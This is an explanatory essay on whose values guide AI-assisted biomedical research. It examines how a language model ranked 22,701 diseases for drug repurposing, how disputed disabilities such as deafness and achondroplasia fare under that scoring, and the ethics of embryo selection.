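# Whose idea of a good life should guide AI-accelerated biomedical research?

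## What AI systems now decide in biomedical research, and the terms of the dispute

A research-ranking system is an AI system whose scores influence which diseases or treatments researchers work on first. Suppose such a system has to rank three projects. The first seeks a treatment for a disease that kills infants in their first year, the second aims to give hearing to children born deaf, and the third looks for the causes of autism in the hope of preventing it. Almost everyone agrees that the first project concerns a disease, and a very bad one. But many Deaf people see themselves as members of a community with its own languages, and many autistic people see autism as one of the ways a mind can work, so they deny that the other two projects concern diseases. Many parents and doctors disagree with them, as do some deaf and autistic people, and the system will rank the projects despite this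 dispute.

Since before this software existed, people have argued about which traits it is right to prevent through prenatal screening and embryo selection. Using AI to plan research raises the same question.

### What the systems do, and who sets their goals

Some AI systems used in biomedicine in 2026 propose hypotheses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Co-Scientist, in which several AI agents generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses, and Robin, which searches the literature, proposes experiments and updates its hypotheses as data come in. Other systems match existing drugs to new diseases. The nonprofit Every Cure does this, and because it has to choose among millions of possible treatments, it also built the Unmet Medical Need Index. *Quantify unmet medical need across the disease landscape* (Sharp, Fragola and colleagues, 2026) presents the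 index, which consists of a language model's scores for 22,701 diseases. Still other systems are meant to rank drug targets, the molecules in the body on which a drug might act. In October 2026 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026) joined an effort to gather data for models that predict how cells respond to an intervention. NIH hopes these models will identify targets and pick out the most promising ideas for laboratory and clinical testing.

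According to King, humans usually choose the domains in which present AI systems work and mostly fix their objectives in advance. The systems rarely decide for themselves which scientific problems are important. King grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5. Even at level 4, where a system runs a whole research programme, humans specify the high-level goals and the ethical limits. So the values come from whoever writes the objective, and the system applies them across far more diseases than any committee could discuss.

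The US government's Genesis Mission is a large example of people setting such goals. The White House's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (November 2025) created it as a federal programme to apply AI to science. The order gives the Secretary of Energy 60 days to list at least 20 challenges of national importance. The president's science adviser then reviews the list and expands it with other agencies, and the Secretary updates it every year to reflect progress, national needs and the administration's research priorities. Agencies may consult whomever they like, but the order's section on choosing challenges mentions only officials and agencies, not organisations of patients or disabled people.

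In July 2026 the Genesis Mission expanded, with more than $5 billion in federal commitments. Its challenges include childhood cancer, new uses for existing drugs and the root causes of chronic disease (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). NIH runs the biomedical arm, which aims to double the pace of biomedical innovation within five to ten years (NIH, *Bio Genesis Mission*). In NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026), its director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that current and planned funding in line with the challenges came to more than $1.2 billion, and promised that AI would not replace scientific judgement and peer review.

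The goal of doubling the pace leaves the direction of research to the list of challenges. HHS, the health department to which NIH belongs, calls the root causes of chronic disease its flagship challenge. The Department of Energy's description of that challenge, *Finding the Root Causes of Chronic Disease*, cites rising rates of "obesity, diabetes, autism, ADHD, and pediatric cancer", and adds that "knowing the causes of disease is the precondition for preventing it." The page thus lists autism with childhood cancer as something to prevent, and gives no argument for doing so. Peer review gives limited protection against this kind of mistake, because reviewers mostly judge proposals under a challenge that officials have already defined.

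In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. "Greatly improved embryo screening will likely make it possible to prevent most genetic disease," Amodei writes, adding that a descendant of the gene-editing technique CRISPR may cure most genetic disease in people already alive. Amodei also expects embryo screening to prevent most mental illness. The essay lists "low-functioning autism" and intellectual disabilities, along with depression and addiction, among the problems that leave hundreds of millions of people with very low quality of life.

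Amodei is describing what might happen if everything goes right, and calls the predictions guesses that could easily be wrong. Amodei also grants that screening embryos for complex traits will be controversial, and that it might select against good traits that happen to go with a disease. Still, Amodei takes a position in the dispute. The vision leaves "genetic disease" undefined, so a reader cannot tell whether the term covers most inherited deafness. Amodei also praises "biological freedom", the idea that everyone should be able to choose what to become, which fits gene therapy for a consenting adult much better than embryo screening, where the parents choose.

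### Three choices that carry values

Anyone who builds a research-ranking system has to choose its disease list, the set of conditions it scores. Leaving a condition off the list gives it no priority, even if the people who live with it badly want research, and including it makes it a candidate for prevention or cure, even if they want neither. The builders must also decide how finely to divide conditions. A single entry for autism covers both people who need care around the clock and people who need very little, so any single score will be wrong for many of them.

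The builders also have to decide how much weight to give each condition. Without weights, a system cannot compare a rare fatal disease with a common nonfatal condition. Two people may agree that deafness belongs on the list and still differ tenfold over how bad it is.

Another choice is whether to respond to a condition with selection before birth, a cure, treatment of symptoms, or social support. This choice is easy to overlook because a single score for each disease leaves it out. Deafness from variants in OTOF, a gene the inner ear needs to pass sound signals to the brain, shows how far the responses can differ. Parents who carry such variants could test their embryos and transfer one that will not be deaf. The FDA, the US drug regulator, has approved a gene therapy, Otarmeni, for children and adults with this deafness, but only for ears that have never had a cochlear implant. The implant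 is another response, an electronic device that bypasses the fault without repairing it. Social support, such as sign language classes for the family, captions and interpreters, does not change the ear.

The FDA's commissioner presented the approval as part of an effort to speed up therapies for "rare diseases with unmet medical needs". Newswav's *FDA Approves First-Ever Gene Therapy for Deafness* reported that advocates in the Deaf community object to how the approval frames deafness. A deaf person could consistently want research on better captioning, accept gene therapy for those who ask for it, and oppose embryo selection. A system that measures only how bad deafness is cannot record that position. People disagree less about the responses to the fatal infant disease, since everyone wants the cure and social support cannot save the child.

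### How testing before birth works

Prenatal screening tests for conditions in the fetus during pregnancy. In one widespread form, a laboratory analyses fragments of placental DNA in the pregnant woman's blood to see whether any chromosome contributes more DNA than expected. Porneso (2026) writes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that screening can reliably detect an extra copy of chromosome 21, 18 or 13 as early as ten weeks into a pregnancy. An extra chromosome 21 causes Down syndrome. A screening result is a probability, so doctors offer to confirm it by testing cells from the placenta or amniotic fluid. No treatment removes the extra chromosome, but parents can use the result to prepare for the child or to end the pregnancy.

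Single-gene embryo testing takes place before pregnancy. The parents go through IVF, an embryologist takes a few cells from each embryo at about five days, and a laboratory checks them for a variant that causes a particular disease. Sickle cell anaemia, for example, causes infections and episodes of severe pain, and comes from a variant in the gene HBB. A child develops it after inheriting that variant from both parents, so if each parent carries one copy, each embryo has a one in four chance of the disease. Out of eight embryos, two on average would have it, and the parents can transfer one of the other six. Laboratory experiments have established how such variants cause disease, so these tests are much more reliable than predictions of complex traits. The test changes which child the parents have and does not treat anyone.

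Polygenic scores extend embryo testing to traits that many genes influence. Large observational studies estimate the effect of each DNA variant, and the score adds these up:

score = (effect of variant 1 × copies of variant 1) + (effect of variant 2 × copies of variant 2) + …

A person has zero, one or two copies of each variant. For height, one copy typically adds between 0.1 and 1 millimetre, so a useful prediction has to add up the effects of many variants. Companies compute this score for every embryo from an IVF cycle and rank the embryos by it. Porneso explains that the gain is modest because embryos from the same parents share about half of their genetic material, ranking needs at least five embryos to work well, and the scores capture only about 10% of the differences in a trait on average. The scores predict less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the underlying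 studies used European populations. Selecting against diseases looks more promising, and a powerful score for type 2 diabetes could lower the risk by as much as 15%.

According to Porneso, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that the evidence so far does not show embryo screening with polygenic scores to be accurate, safe or useful to patients, and the International Society of Psychiatric Genetics does not recommend the scores for clinical use. Amodei's hope of preventing most mental illness through embryo screening therefore depends on science that does not exist yet. Companies still sell the tests. Nucleus Genomics, a US startup, says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026). In *Embryo testing* (2026), Ilic points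 out that the technology now yields more information about embryos than is clinically useful, and asks where to draw the line.

### Putting a number on how bad a condition is

Health economists measure the burden of a condition in two units. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a quality score, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is a year of healthy life lost to early death or to living with a condition. For years lived with the condition, the calculation uses a disability weight, a number from 0 to 1 for how much health the condition takes away. These weights come from surveys in which people compare states of health.

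Take some invented numbers and a normal lifespan of 80 years. A child with the fatal infant disease lives for one year at a quality of 0.5. That makes 0.5 QALYs where a healthy child would have had 80, a loss of 79.5. In DALYs, 79 years go to early death and half a year to illness, which again makes 79.5. A deaf child lives for 80 years, and suppose that the quality score is 0.8 and the disability weight 0.2. The child has 64 QALYs, a loss of 16, and the DALY sum is 80 × 0.2, also 16. (The two units agree here only because the example takes the disability weight to be one minus the quality score. Real studies may not.)

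If 100 children a year are born with the infant disease and 1,000 are born deaf, the infant disease accounts for 7,950 DALYs and deafness for 16,000, so deafness ranks first. With the same medical facts but a disability weight of 0.05, deafness accounts for 4,000 DALYs and ranks below the infant disease. The order flips at a weight of about 0.1. Someone who holds the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes's mere-difference view, on which disability does not by itself make a life worse, might argue for a weight of 0, at least if the weight is supposed to measure how good a life is. Deafness would then add no DALYs, however many children were born deaf.

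### The medical and social models of disability

Much of the disagreement about lists, weights and responses stems from two accounts of disability. On the medical model, disability is a fault in a person's body or mind that causes disadvantages, and the right response is to prevent, cure or treat it. The social model, which disabled activists in Britain developed from the 1970s onwards, distinguishes impairment, the bodily or mental difference itself, from disability, the disadvantage that society adds by arranging things for people without that difference. When a deaf patient cannot follow what a doctor is saying, the problem is the patient's hearing on the medical model and the hospital's failure to provide an interpreter on the social model.

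The infant disease is a hard case for the social model, because no change in society would keep the child alive. Deafness is awkward for the medical model, because the same degree of hearing loss limits a person much less in a town where most of the neighbours sign, and a fixed disability weight doesn't reflect this. Both models seem necessary to explain autism, since some of its difficulties come from other people's expectations and others, such as pain from ordinary noise, would remain in a kinder society. Compromise is possible, since a doctor who accepts the medical model can support interpreters and an activist who accepts the social model can want better pain relief. The models conflict most sharply over selection before birth, which removes the need for support by ensuring that a different child is born.

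If people keep disagreeing about this, a system that ranks research needs a way to proceed without their agreement. There are three main proposals. Under aggregation, the system would combine everyone's judgements or welfare into one ranking by a stated rule. Under deference, it would follow the judgement of a chosen group, such as people with the condition, parents, doctors or public bodies. Under pluralism, it would keep several value rankings without reducing them to one.

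## How one AI system ranked 22,701 diseases for research

Every Cure ranked diseases without waiting for people to agree about them. According to 6abc's *Overheard with Ajay Raju featuring Dr. David Fajgenbaum* (2026), the nonprofit matches 4,000 drugs against 18,000 diseases, or about 75 million combinations. No team of doctors could review that many by hand, so the Unmet Medical Need Index helps the nonprofit decide where to look first by estimating how badly patients with each disease need a new treatment.

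### Where the list of diseases comes from

Sharp and colleagues took their disease list from Mondo, an ontology, which is a catalogue that also records how its entries are related in a form computers can use. Vasilevsky, Toro and colleagues explain in *Mondo* (2025) that the editors built it by merging 21 older resources, which together had about 100,000 entries. (Elliott Sharp of Every Cure is one of that paper's many authors.) Once a month, software compares Mondo with the latest versions of sources such as Orphanet, a European database of rare diseases. If a curator confirms that an entry has no match in Mondo, it is added as a new disease. The editors also add newly discovered conditions when a peer-reviewed publication or a clinical consensus supports them. So a condition mostly gets onto the list because doctors or geneticists have already described it as a disease elsewhere.

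Mondo's *FAQs* distinguish diseases from traits. A disease has a cause, known or unknown, one or more observable features, and a characteristic course over time, which may be progressive or static. It may also have a typical response to treatment. A trait, or "phenotypic feature", is a component of a disease, and many diseases can share the same trait, such as tremor. The editors admit that the distinction is not always clear. Diabetes, for example, is both a disease and a feature of other diseases.

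This rule doesn't require a disease to cause harm. Deafness that comes from a single gene variant and stays the same for life has a cause, a feature and a static course, so it qualifies whatever deaf people think of it. Mondo includes inherited hearing loss, and Human Cell Atlas' *All terms in MONDO* lists "hearing loss, autosomal dominant 82". Read literally, the rule would also admit red hair. The editors presumably use common sense in that case, but people don't share a common-sense view of deafness or autism, so philosophers have proposed stricter definitions.

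When people disagree about how to classify a disease, the editors can often keep both answers. Diabetes, for example, appears under disorders of the pancreas and under disorders of glucose metabolism. But the editors have to choose yes or no when the question is whether something is a disease at all. To decide, according to Vasilevsky and colleagues, they read the literature, ask specialists and gather input from "medical professionals, clinical researchers, and/or patient advocacy groups". The "and/or" means they can settle a case without hearing from any patients. Patient groups did take part in a workshop on epilepsy in 2024 and 2025. The editors normally give at least two months' notice before retiring an entry. Anyone can object on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but a Deaf association would have to know to object there.

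### What Every Cure filters out

Every Cure keeps its own narrower list for matching drugs to diseases. Its *Diseases List* describes the aim as separating out diseases that a drug can target. Annotators sorted Mondo's entries by hand into three levels. "Groupings", such as neurodegenerative disease, are too broad for one drug. "Subgroups" are clinically identical versions of a disease, such as the forms of Alzheimer disease numbered 17 and 18. Between these are the "clinically recognized" diseases, such as Alzheimer disease, which a physician and a patient with the diagnosis would both recognise. People can recognise a condition without agreeing that it is a disease, as a deaf person may with deafness. Every Cure acknowledges that defining disease is very complex and says that the levels only help people to navigate the catalogue.

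Every Cure's *Disease List Entry (schema class)* documents further markers. A medical expert can include or exclude an entry by hand. Other markers identify entries that are only a susceptibility to a disease, or a defect in a biochemical pathway, "rather than a proper disease". The schema describes paraphilic disorders, which involve atypical sexual interests, the same way, even though psychiatric manuals list them as disorders. No marker records whether affected people dispute that their condition is a disease. The overall filter is meant to keep diseases that drugs can treat, and Every Cure warns that it is an early version, not ready for regular use.

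The labels aren't always reliable either. A sample table in the documentation includes partial colour blindness, which one grouping scheme files under psychiatric disorders.

### Eleven scores for every disease

The index covers every human disease in Mondo, including broad groupings. Mondo's editors say Parkinson disease is a grouping rather than a disease entity because it has narrower entries beneath it, but the index scores it like any other entry.

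Sharp and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each of 11 criteria. In each prompt, they told GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, to act as a doctor and professor of epidemiology who wants to set research priorities. They described five levels of the criterion and had the model score each disease from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning greater unmet need. They set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary at random, to zero. The model produced almost 250,000 scores in about an hour, for about $120.

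The model returned only numbers, so nobody can check why a disease got a particular score. Sharp and colleagues noticed that when the model was given a long descriptive name such as "epilepsy-microcephaly-skeletal dysplasia syndrome", it sometimes scored epilepsy instead of the syndrome. They changed the prompts to reduce this mistake, and suggest that future versions have the model write out its reasoning before it gives a number.

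A weighted sum then turns the 11 scores into one total:

total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … + (weight 11 × score 11)

| Weight | Patient suffering | Standard of care | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mortality | Disease modification | – |
| 0.75 | QALYs lost | Adverse events | – |
| 0.5 | Duration | Route of administration | – |
| 0.25 | Commonality | Frequency of administration | Regulatory barriers; robust supply; cost to patients |

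"Mortality" means death within five years, and "disease modification" means whether existing treatment changes the course of the disease or only eases symptoms. The weights add up to 5.75, so a disease that scores 1 on every criterion totals 5.75, and one that scores 5 on every criterion totals 28.75.

Every Cure chose these weights to favour rare diseases that kill or disable people and have no effective treatment. The number of patients hardly affects the total, since going from the bottom to the top of the commonality scale changes it by one point, whereas a DALY calculation multiplies the burden by the number of people. The result in the example of the fatal infant disease and deafness depended partly on ten times as many children being born deaf. In this index, that difference could change the total by at most one point.

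### What a disputed score is worth

If the model gives a contested condition a 4 for QALYs lost and people with the condition would give it a 2, the two totals differ by 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 points.

In the totals that Sharp and colleagues print, multiple system atrophy, a fatal brain disease that resembles Parkinson disease, scores 23.25, and Parkinson disease scores 18.50. The 4.75-point gap reflects a large medical difference, since Parkinson disease has several approved treatments and multiple system atrophy has only off-label drugs that ease symptoms. A two-point dispute about QALYs lost would change a disease's total by almost a third of that gap. That change is also nearly as large as the 1.75-point difference between two forms of Gaucher disease, an inherited metabolic disorder, that have no approved therapy.

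A shift of 1.5 points moves a disease by roughly 2,500 places on average, and probably by more where many diseases have similar totals. This estimate comes from comparing two diseases that are 12.5 points and about 21,000 places apart. Timothy syndrome, a severe genetic disorder that often kills in childhood, scores 24.25 and ranks 959th. Lown-Ganong-Levine syndrome, a heart-rhythm condition that often causes no symptoms, scores 11.75 and ranks 21,935th.

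Every Cure has published the totals for all the diseases, and the article prints twelve of them. The twelve are used in comparisons where doctors already know the right answer, such as Timothy syndrome against Lown-Ganong-Levine syndrome, and the index gets these right. This is some evidence that the scores track medical severity. But none of the twelve is a condition that many people refuse to call a disease, such as deafness, autism or Down syndrome, so the comparisons don't show how the index handles those.

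The problem may lie with conditions like achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism and one of the 40 diseases on which Sharp and colleagues tested the model. In material on a treatment for achondroplasia, NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, recorded that some people do not think the condition needs a cure or treatment, although it can cause complications that need treating. Some participants in a workshop felt strongly that people should have support to live well without intervention. Participants also heard that life expectancy is close to normal.

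A person who takes this view would presumably want a low score for QALYs lost. Even with that score, achondroplasia would not fall to the bottom of the ranking, because the index also gives points for long duration and for having no treatment that changes the condition. Sharp and colleagues use achondroplasia as their example of a disease that drugs do little to modify. If it scored 5 on both duration and disease modification, those two criteria would add (4 × 0.5) + (4 × 1) = 6 points to the minimum score, while moving from 1 to 5 on QALYs lost adds only 3. Because the index adds its criteria instead of multiplying them, a lifelong condition that did no harm at all would still score points for having no cure.

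This seems to be a poor measure of need when the people who have a condition do not want a cure. One fix would be to weight the lack of treatment by the harm the condition causes, much as a DALY calculation multiplies years by a disability weight. The ranking would then depend more on the disputed judgement of harm, but at least people would be arguing about the number that determined the ranking.

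### How well the model matches the experts

Three members of the team served as the experts: a physician, a pharmaceutical scientist and a specialist in biomedical informatics. They chose the 40 test diseases, and the physician and the pharmaceutical scientist independently scored each one on the 11 criteria. Their scores were identical in 326 of 440 cases, one point apart in 90 and two points apart in 24. The informatics specialist helped settle the larger differences. The team then revised the prompts, about seven times each on average, until the model's scores were close enough to the experts' scores on 30 of the diseases. They kept the other ten to test the final prompts.

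In the table, Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly the model and the experts ranked the 40 diseases, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column shows how far the model's average score was above or below the experts' on the 30 development diseases.

| Criterion | Weight | Rank correlation | Model's average minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 1 | 0.845 | +0.57 |
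| Disease modification | 1 | 0.037 | −0.33 |
| QALYs lost | 0.75 | 0.822 | +0.80 |
| Adverse events | 0.75 | 0.674 | +1.40 |
| Duration | 0.5 | 0.440 | +0.07 |
| Route of administration | 0.5 | 0.737 | −0.20 |
| Commonality | 0.25 | 0.653 | +0.17 |
| Frequency of administration | 0.25 | 0.045 | +0.65 |
| Cost to patients | 0.25 | 0.653 | +0.90 |
| Robust supply | 0.25 | 0.231 | +0.92 |
| Regulatory barriers | 0.25 | −0.084 | +0.60 |

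The correlations for mortality and QALYs lost are high, although the team had tuned the prompts on 30 of the 40 diseases used to calculate them. The result for disease modification is bad, because the model's order is almost unrelated to the experts'. This criterion has the joint highest weight and is central to the idea of *unmet* need. Sharp and colleagues point out that the model's and experts' averages on it do not differ significantly, but a model can get the average right while giving the high scores to the wrong diseases. It typically missed the experts' score by 1.4 points.

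The paper also states that no criterion combined a low correlation with a significant difference between the model and the experts, and concludes that the scores suit their purpose. But frequency of administration (correlation 0.045, p = 0.034) and robust supply (correlation 0.231, p = 0.004) both did, according to the paper's own figures. These criteria carry little weight, so they affect the totals only slightly, but the validation is weaker than the paper's summary implies.

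The model rated QALYs lost 0.80 points higher than the experts did, which is the important finding for contested conditions. The ranking would stay the same if the model did this equally for every disease, but disabilities would move up if it exaggerated more for them than for cancers, for example. With 40 diseases, it is hard to tell which happened. The adverse events score, which is meant to measure the side effects of treatments, may make this worse. Sharp and colleagues suspect that the model was partly scoring the symptoms of the disease, in which case its rating of how bad a disease is would count twice in the total.

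### Why agreement with three professionals is not enough

Even a perfect correlation would show only that the model can reproduce the judgement of three people with careers in medicine or biomedical science, who worked mainly from research articles, clinical guidelines and disease databases. If people in that position tend to overestimate how bad a condition is for those who live with it, a model that matches their judgement will make the same mistake. People with a condition often do rate their own lives higher than outsiders expect.

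The correlation is also nearly blind to disagreements about a few conditions. For 40 diseases without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (40 × 1,599)

Suppose that affected people agree with the experts about everything except achondroplasia, which they place 20 ranks lower. Achondroplasia adds 20² = 400 to the sum of squared rank differences, and the 20 diseases that each move up one place add 1 apiece. The sum is 420, and the correlation is still 0.96. So people with achondroplasia could think that the experts had ranked their condition half the list too high, and the correlation would still be higher than any that Sharp and colleagues report. Affected people and doctors probably agree well enough about most of the diseases that Sharp and colleagues name, such as brain cancer, stroke and the common wart.

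In a better test, researchers would recruit people with each contested condition and, separately, their families, and compare their scores with the model's one condition at a time. They would need far more than three raters. They would also have to decide what to do when people with the same condition disagree, whereas the two experts could mostly settle their disagreements by discussion.

### The authors' caveats, and where the scores go

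Sharp and colleagues call the weights subjective. They set the weights according to Every Cure's priorities, and say that anyone considering different ones should check how sensitive the results are. In a hypothetical case, one disease is lifelong, kills nobody and has no disease-modifying treatment, while another is fatal but doctors can partly treat it. If the two were equal on the other seven criteria, which one ranked higher could depend on the weights.

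| | Duration | QALYs lost | Mortality | Disease modification | Sum with Every Cure's weights | Sum with mortality at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong condition | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 10.75 | 10.25 |
| Fatal disease | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12.25 | 9.75 |

The fatal disease ranks higher with Every Cure's weights, but halving the weight on mortality puts the lifelong condition first. If people with that condition then persuaded the raters to lower its QALYs lost from 3 to 1, the fatal disease would rank first again. So the choice of weights can determine whether a dispute about a disability affects the ranking.

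Another caveat is that the model learned about diseases from biomedical texts, which reflect medicine's existing priorities, so its scores are not an independent measure of need. Sharp and colleagues answer that users can partly correct for this by changing the weights. A related project, the University of Pennsylvania's *Drug Repurposing Impact Project*, lets users do so on a dashboard. Changing the weights helps if the texts reflect too much emphasis across medicine on, say, common diseases, but not if they exaggerate how bad one condition is compared with others. Any positive weight on QALYs lost brings that error into the total, and a weight of zero would also discard the model's information about the suffering that motor neurone disease causes.

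Every Cure feeds the scores into the algorithm that recommends treatments to its medical team, so that diseases with high unmet need get priority. The scores also help to decide which drug-disease pairs get analyses that need more computing power. Separate scores estimate whether a drug could plausibly work against a disease, and Every Cure stresses that these predictions are for research only and need independent validation. The medical team treats the need ranking as one aid among several, so it can demote a disease that scored too high, but it may never see one that scored too low.

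In *Unlocking Cures for Those Who Need Them Most*, Every Cure promises to engage patient advocacy groups in each step of its repurposing process. But for the index, Every Cure set the weights and three professionals supplied the standard that the model had to match. Of the three proposals for handling disagreement, this is closest to deference, in this case to a small group of professionals.

### What language models favour without a ranking rule

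Every Cure at least gave its model a rule that outsiders can read and criticise. Someone could instead ask a language model what matters most, without giving it a rule. In 2026, two overlapping teams of researchers tested what models choose when nobody tells them how to rank values. The tests used clinical decisions, not research priorities. Both teams used four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's choices), beneficence (improving the patient's health), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (sharing resources fairly).

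In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built a test called VALUEPRISM from 50 clinical dilemmas. In one of them, the doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily or discharge them. Twelve models answered each case ten times, in the role of an experienced physician, and 25 US physicians answered each case once. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. But a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and it was no less consistent in the cases that divided the physicians.

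To infer priorities from these choices, the researchers noted whether each option promotes a value (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0). For each value, Δ is the first option's number minus the second's. They then fitted one weight *w* per value:

log-odds of choosing the first option = w(autonomy) × Δ(autonomy) + w(beneficence) × Δ(beneficence) + w(nonmaleficence) × Δ(nonmaleficence) + w(justice) × Δ(justice)

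With the weights converted into shares of 100%, autonomy came to 43.7% for the physicians as a group. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range of the individual physicians. The other four, including GPT 5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8%. The exact shares are sensitive to judgments about which values each option promotes. When other physicians made those judgments again, the top value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, though the order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less.

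In their written answers, the models usually mentioned values on both sides before recommending one option. A user who reads a single balanced answer may not realise that the model would favour the same side almost every time. A patient can ask another doctor, but when one model advises everyone, all of its advice reflects the same priorities. The same concern applies to a research-ranking system that relies on one model for every score.

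Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, looked at rare diseases in particular. They had GPT-4.1 write short cases from databases of rare diseases, and after reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds had checked them, 208 remained. In one, a woman with a worsening inherited movement disorder asks for an experimental gene therapy that has helped some patients and seriously harmed nearly as many. Eleven models had to choose between two defensible actions and reply with a single letter. For each value, the researchers computed a win rate:

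win rate = cases in which the model chose the value ÷ cases in which the value was at stake

Justice had the highest win rate in all 11 models, ranging from 57% to 70%, where chance would give 50%. Its win rate was near 69% in GPT-4o, the model behind Every Cure's index.

"Justice" covered several ideas. The models mostly chose what Zhao and colleagues call equality, or equal distribution of resources, and less often chose priority for the sickest. The definition of equality covers whether a very expensive therapy is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget, so a model could score points for equality by refusing one patient a costly drug. Every Cure wants almost the opposite, since it designed its weights to favour rare diseases with high mortality and no good treatment.

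It is not clear that the models generally prefer justice, however. Their choices depended heavily on who was making the decision. On a scale from 0 to 1, the chosen value's association with the decision-maker was 0.504, while its association with which model answered was only 0.067. In the GPT models, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.71 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did. Nearly all the cases about justice involved committees, so the data cannot show whether the models prefer justice or tend to give the answer people expect from a committee. This could also explain why the models looked more alike here than in VALUEPRISM, where every model spoke as a physician advising a patient.

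Every Cure's prompts also assign the model a role, that of a doctor and professor of epidemiology. The role has less influence here because the criteria are fixed, so the model doesn't have to choose between need and equality. But the model still has to estimate how many QALYs people lose to a condition, and its estimate might differ if it were given the role of a person with achondroplasia. Rerunning all 22,701 diseases with another role would cost about $120.

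## The case for choosing embryos by expected wellbeing

To score diseases, Every Cure's model has to estimate how much worse each one makes a person's life. Some philosophers think parents should make the same kind of estimate when they choose an embryo. In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu gave this view its best-known defence and called it procreative beneficence. He argued that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one whose life they can expect to go best, or at least as well as any other's, given the information they have.

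### Savulescu's argument

Savulescu begins with a couple who have two embryos from IVF. The test results are the same except that embryo B has a predisposition to asthma. Savulescu thinks the couple should transfer embryo A. The child from B might never get asthma, or might be happier for some other reason, but the parents know one thing that counts against B and nothing that counts in its favour. The general argument goes roughly like this:

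1. Parents who have several embryos and want one child have to choose, and picking at random is also a way of choosing.
2. If they have information about how well each possible child's life would go, they have a reason to use it.
3. Disease is a reason to reject an embryo only because disease tends to make a life go worse.
4. Some genes that do not cause disease, such as those that influence intelligence, also affect how well a life goes.
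5. So parents should use all the available information about expected wellbeing, and not only the information about disease.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Asthma matters because it leaves people breathless at night, and a gene variant that caused the same misery without counting as a disease would be just as good a reason to prefer another embryo. A system that ranked research on this principle could score any trait by its effect on wellbeing, without anyone having to settle what counts as a disease.

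When Savulescu says parents "should" choose this way, he means that they have good reason to and that others may try to persuade them, but not that the state may force them. Savulescu and Kahane (2009) write of "a significant moral reason" in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*. Critics have accused Savulescu of blurring the difference between a modest claim, that parents have a reason to prefer the child with the better prospects, and a much stronger one, that they must produce the best child possible. Even very good parents don't do everything they think would be best for the children they already have. The modest claim survives this criticism, since a couple can have a reason to select and a better reason not to, such as not wanting to go through IVF.

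### Whether anyone can say which life is best

Savulescu argues that parents can follow the principle without a complete account of the best life. Philosophers disagree about whether wellbeing consists in pleasure, in getting what one wants, or in goods such as friendship and knowledge, but constant pain makes a life worse on any of these views. He adds that some abilities, such as a good memory, help with almost any plan of life, so parents can favour them without deciding how the child should live.

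This works well for the fatal infant disease but less well for deafness, because people disagree about whether deafness makes a life go worse. It also gives little help with trade-offs, since hardly anyone could say how much extra risk of depression a better memory would be worth. The principle lets parents choose any embryo whose expected life is at least as good as the others', so if two lives seem about equally good, they can take either. But a system that ranks research has to compare thousands of conditions, and it will face hard comparisons far more often than any couple does.

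### Parents' freedom to use information

One can also argue for embryo testing without knowing which life is best. In Human Progress' *The potential of embryonic screening*, the philosopher Jessica Flanigan defends parents' access to information about their embryos and argues that the ethical drawbacks of letting them use it do not outweigh the benefits.

The case from freedom starts from the idea that adults may decide whether to have children, when and with whom. In IVF somebody has to pick an embryo anyway, and in the early days doctors simply picked whichever looked healthiest. Genetic information gives parents another basis for a decision that is already theirs. So anyone who wants to withhold it should show that using it would harm someone. (People who hold the expressivist objection, that selecting against a disability sends a demeaning message about disabled people, think that it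 does.)

Procreative autonomy, which leaves the choice of embryo to the parents' own values, can conflict with procreative beneficence. A couple who passed over a healthier embryo to get a taller child would be within their freedom, but would be ignoring what Savulescu thinks they have most reason to do. Savulescu and Kahane argue that procreative beneficence is the better principle. Still, one can consistently hold that parents ought to choose one embryo and that the law should let them choose another, which is roughly Savulescu's position.

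The ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), agrees that doctors should respect patients' choices, but says that autonomy alone cannot justify widespread use of a technology whose science and ethics remain unsettled. The scientific part of this objection seems right, because the freedom to use information has little value if the information is wrong. But that part would no longer apply if the tests became accurate.

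### Why selection is not a cure

Suppose a couple has embryo A, with a low risk of heart disease, and embryo B, with a high risk. They transfer A, and their daughter Anna grows up with a healthy heart. If they had transferred B, Anna would not have existed, and the couple would have had a different child, Ben. So the choice did not make Anna healthier than she would otherwise have been.

Suppose they transfer B, and Ben develops heart disease at 50. As long as his life is worth living, he cannot say that his parents made him worse off, because his only alternative was never to exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A choice can seem to lead to a worse outcome even though it is worse for nobody, because it determines who will exist.

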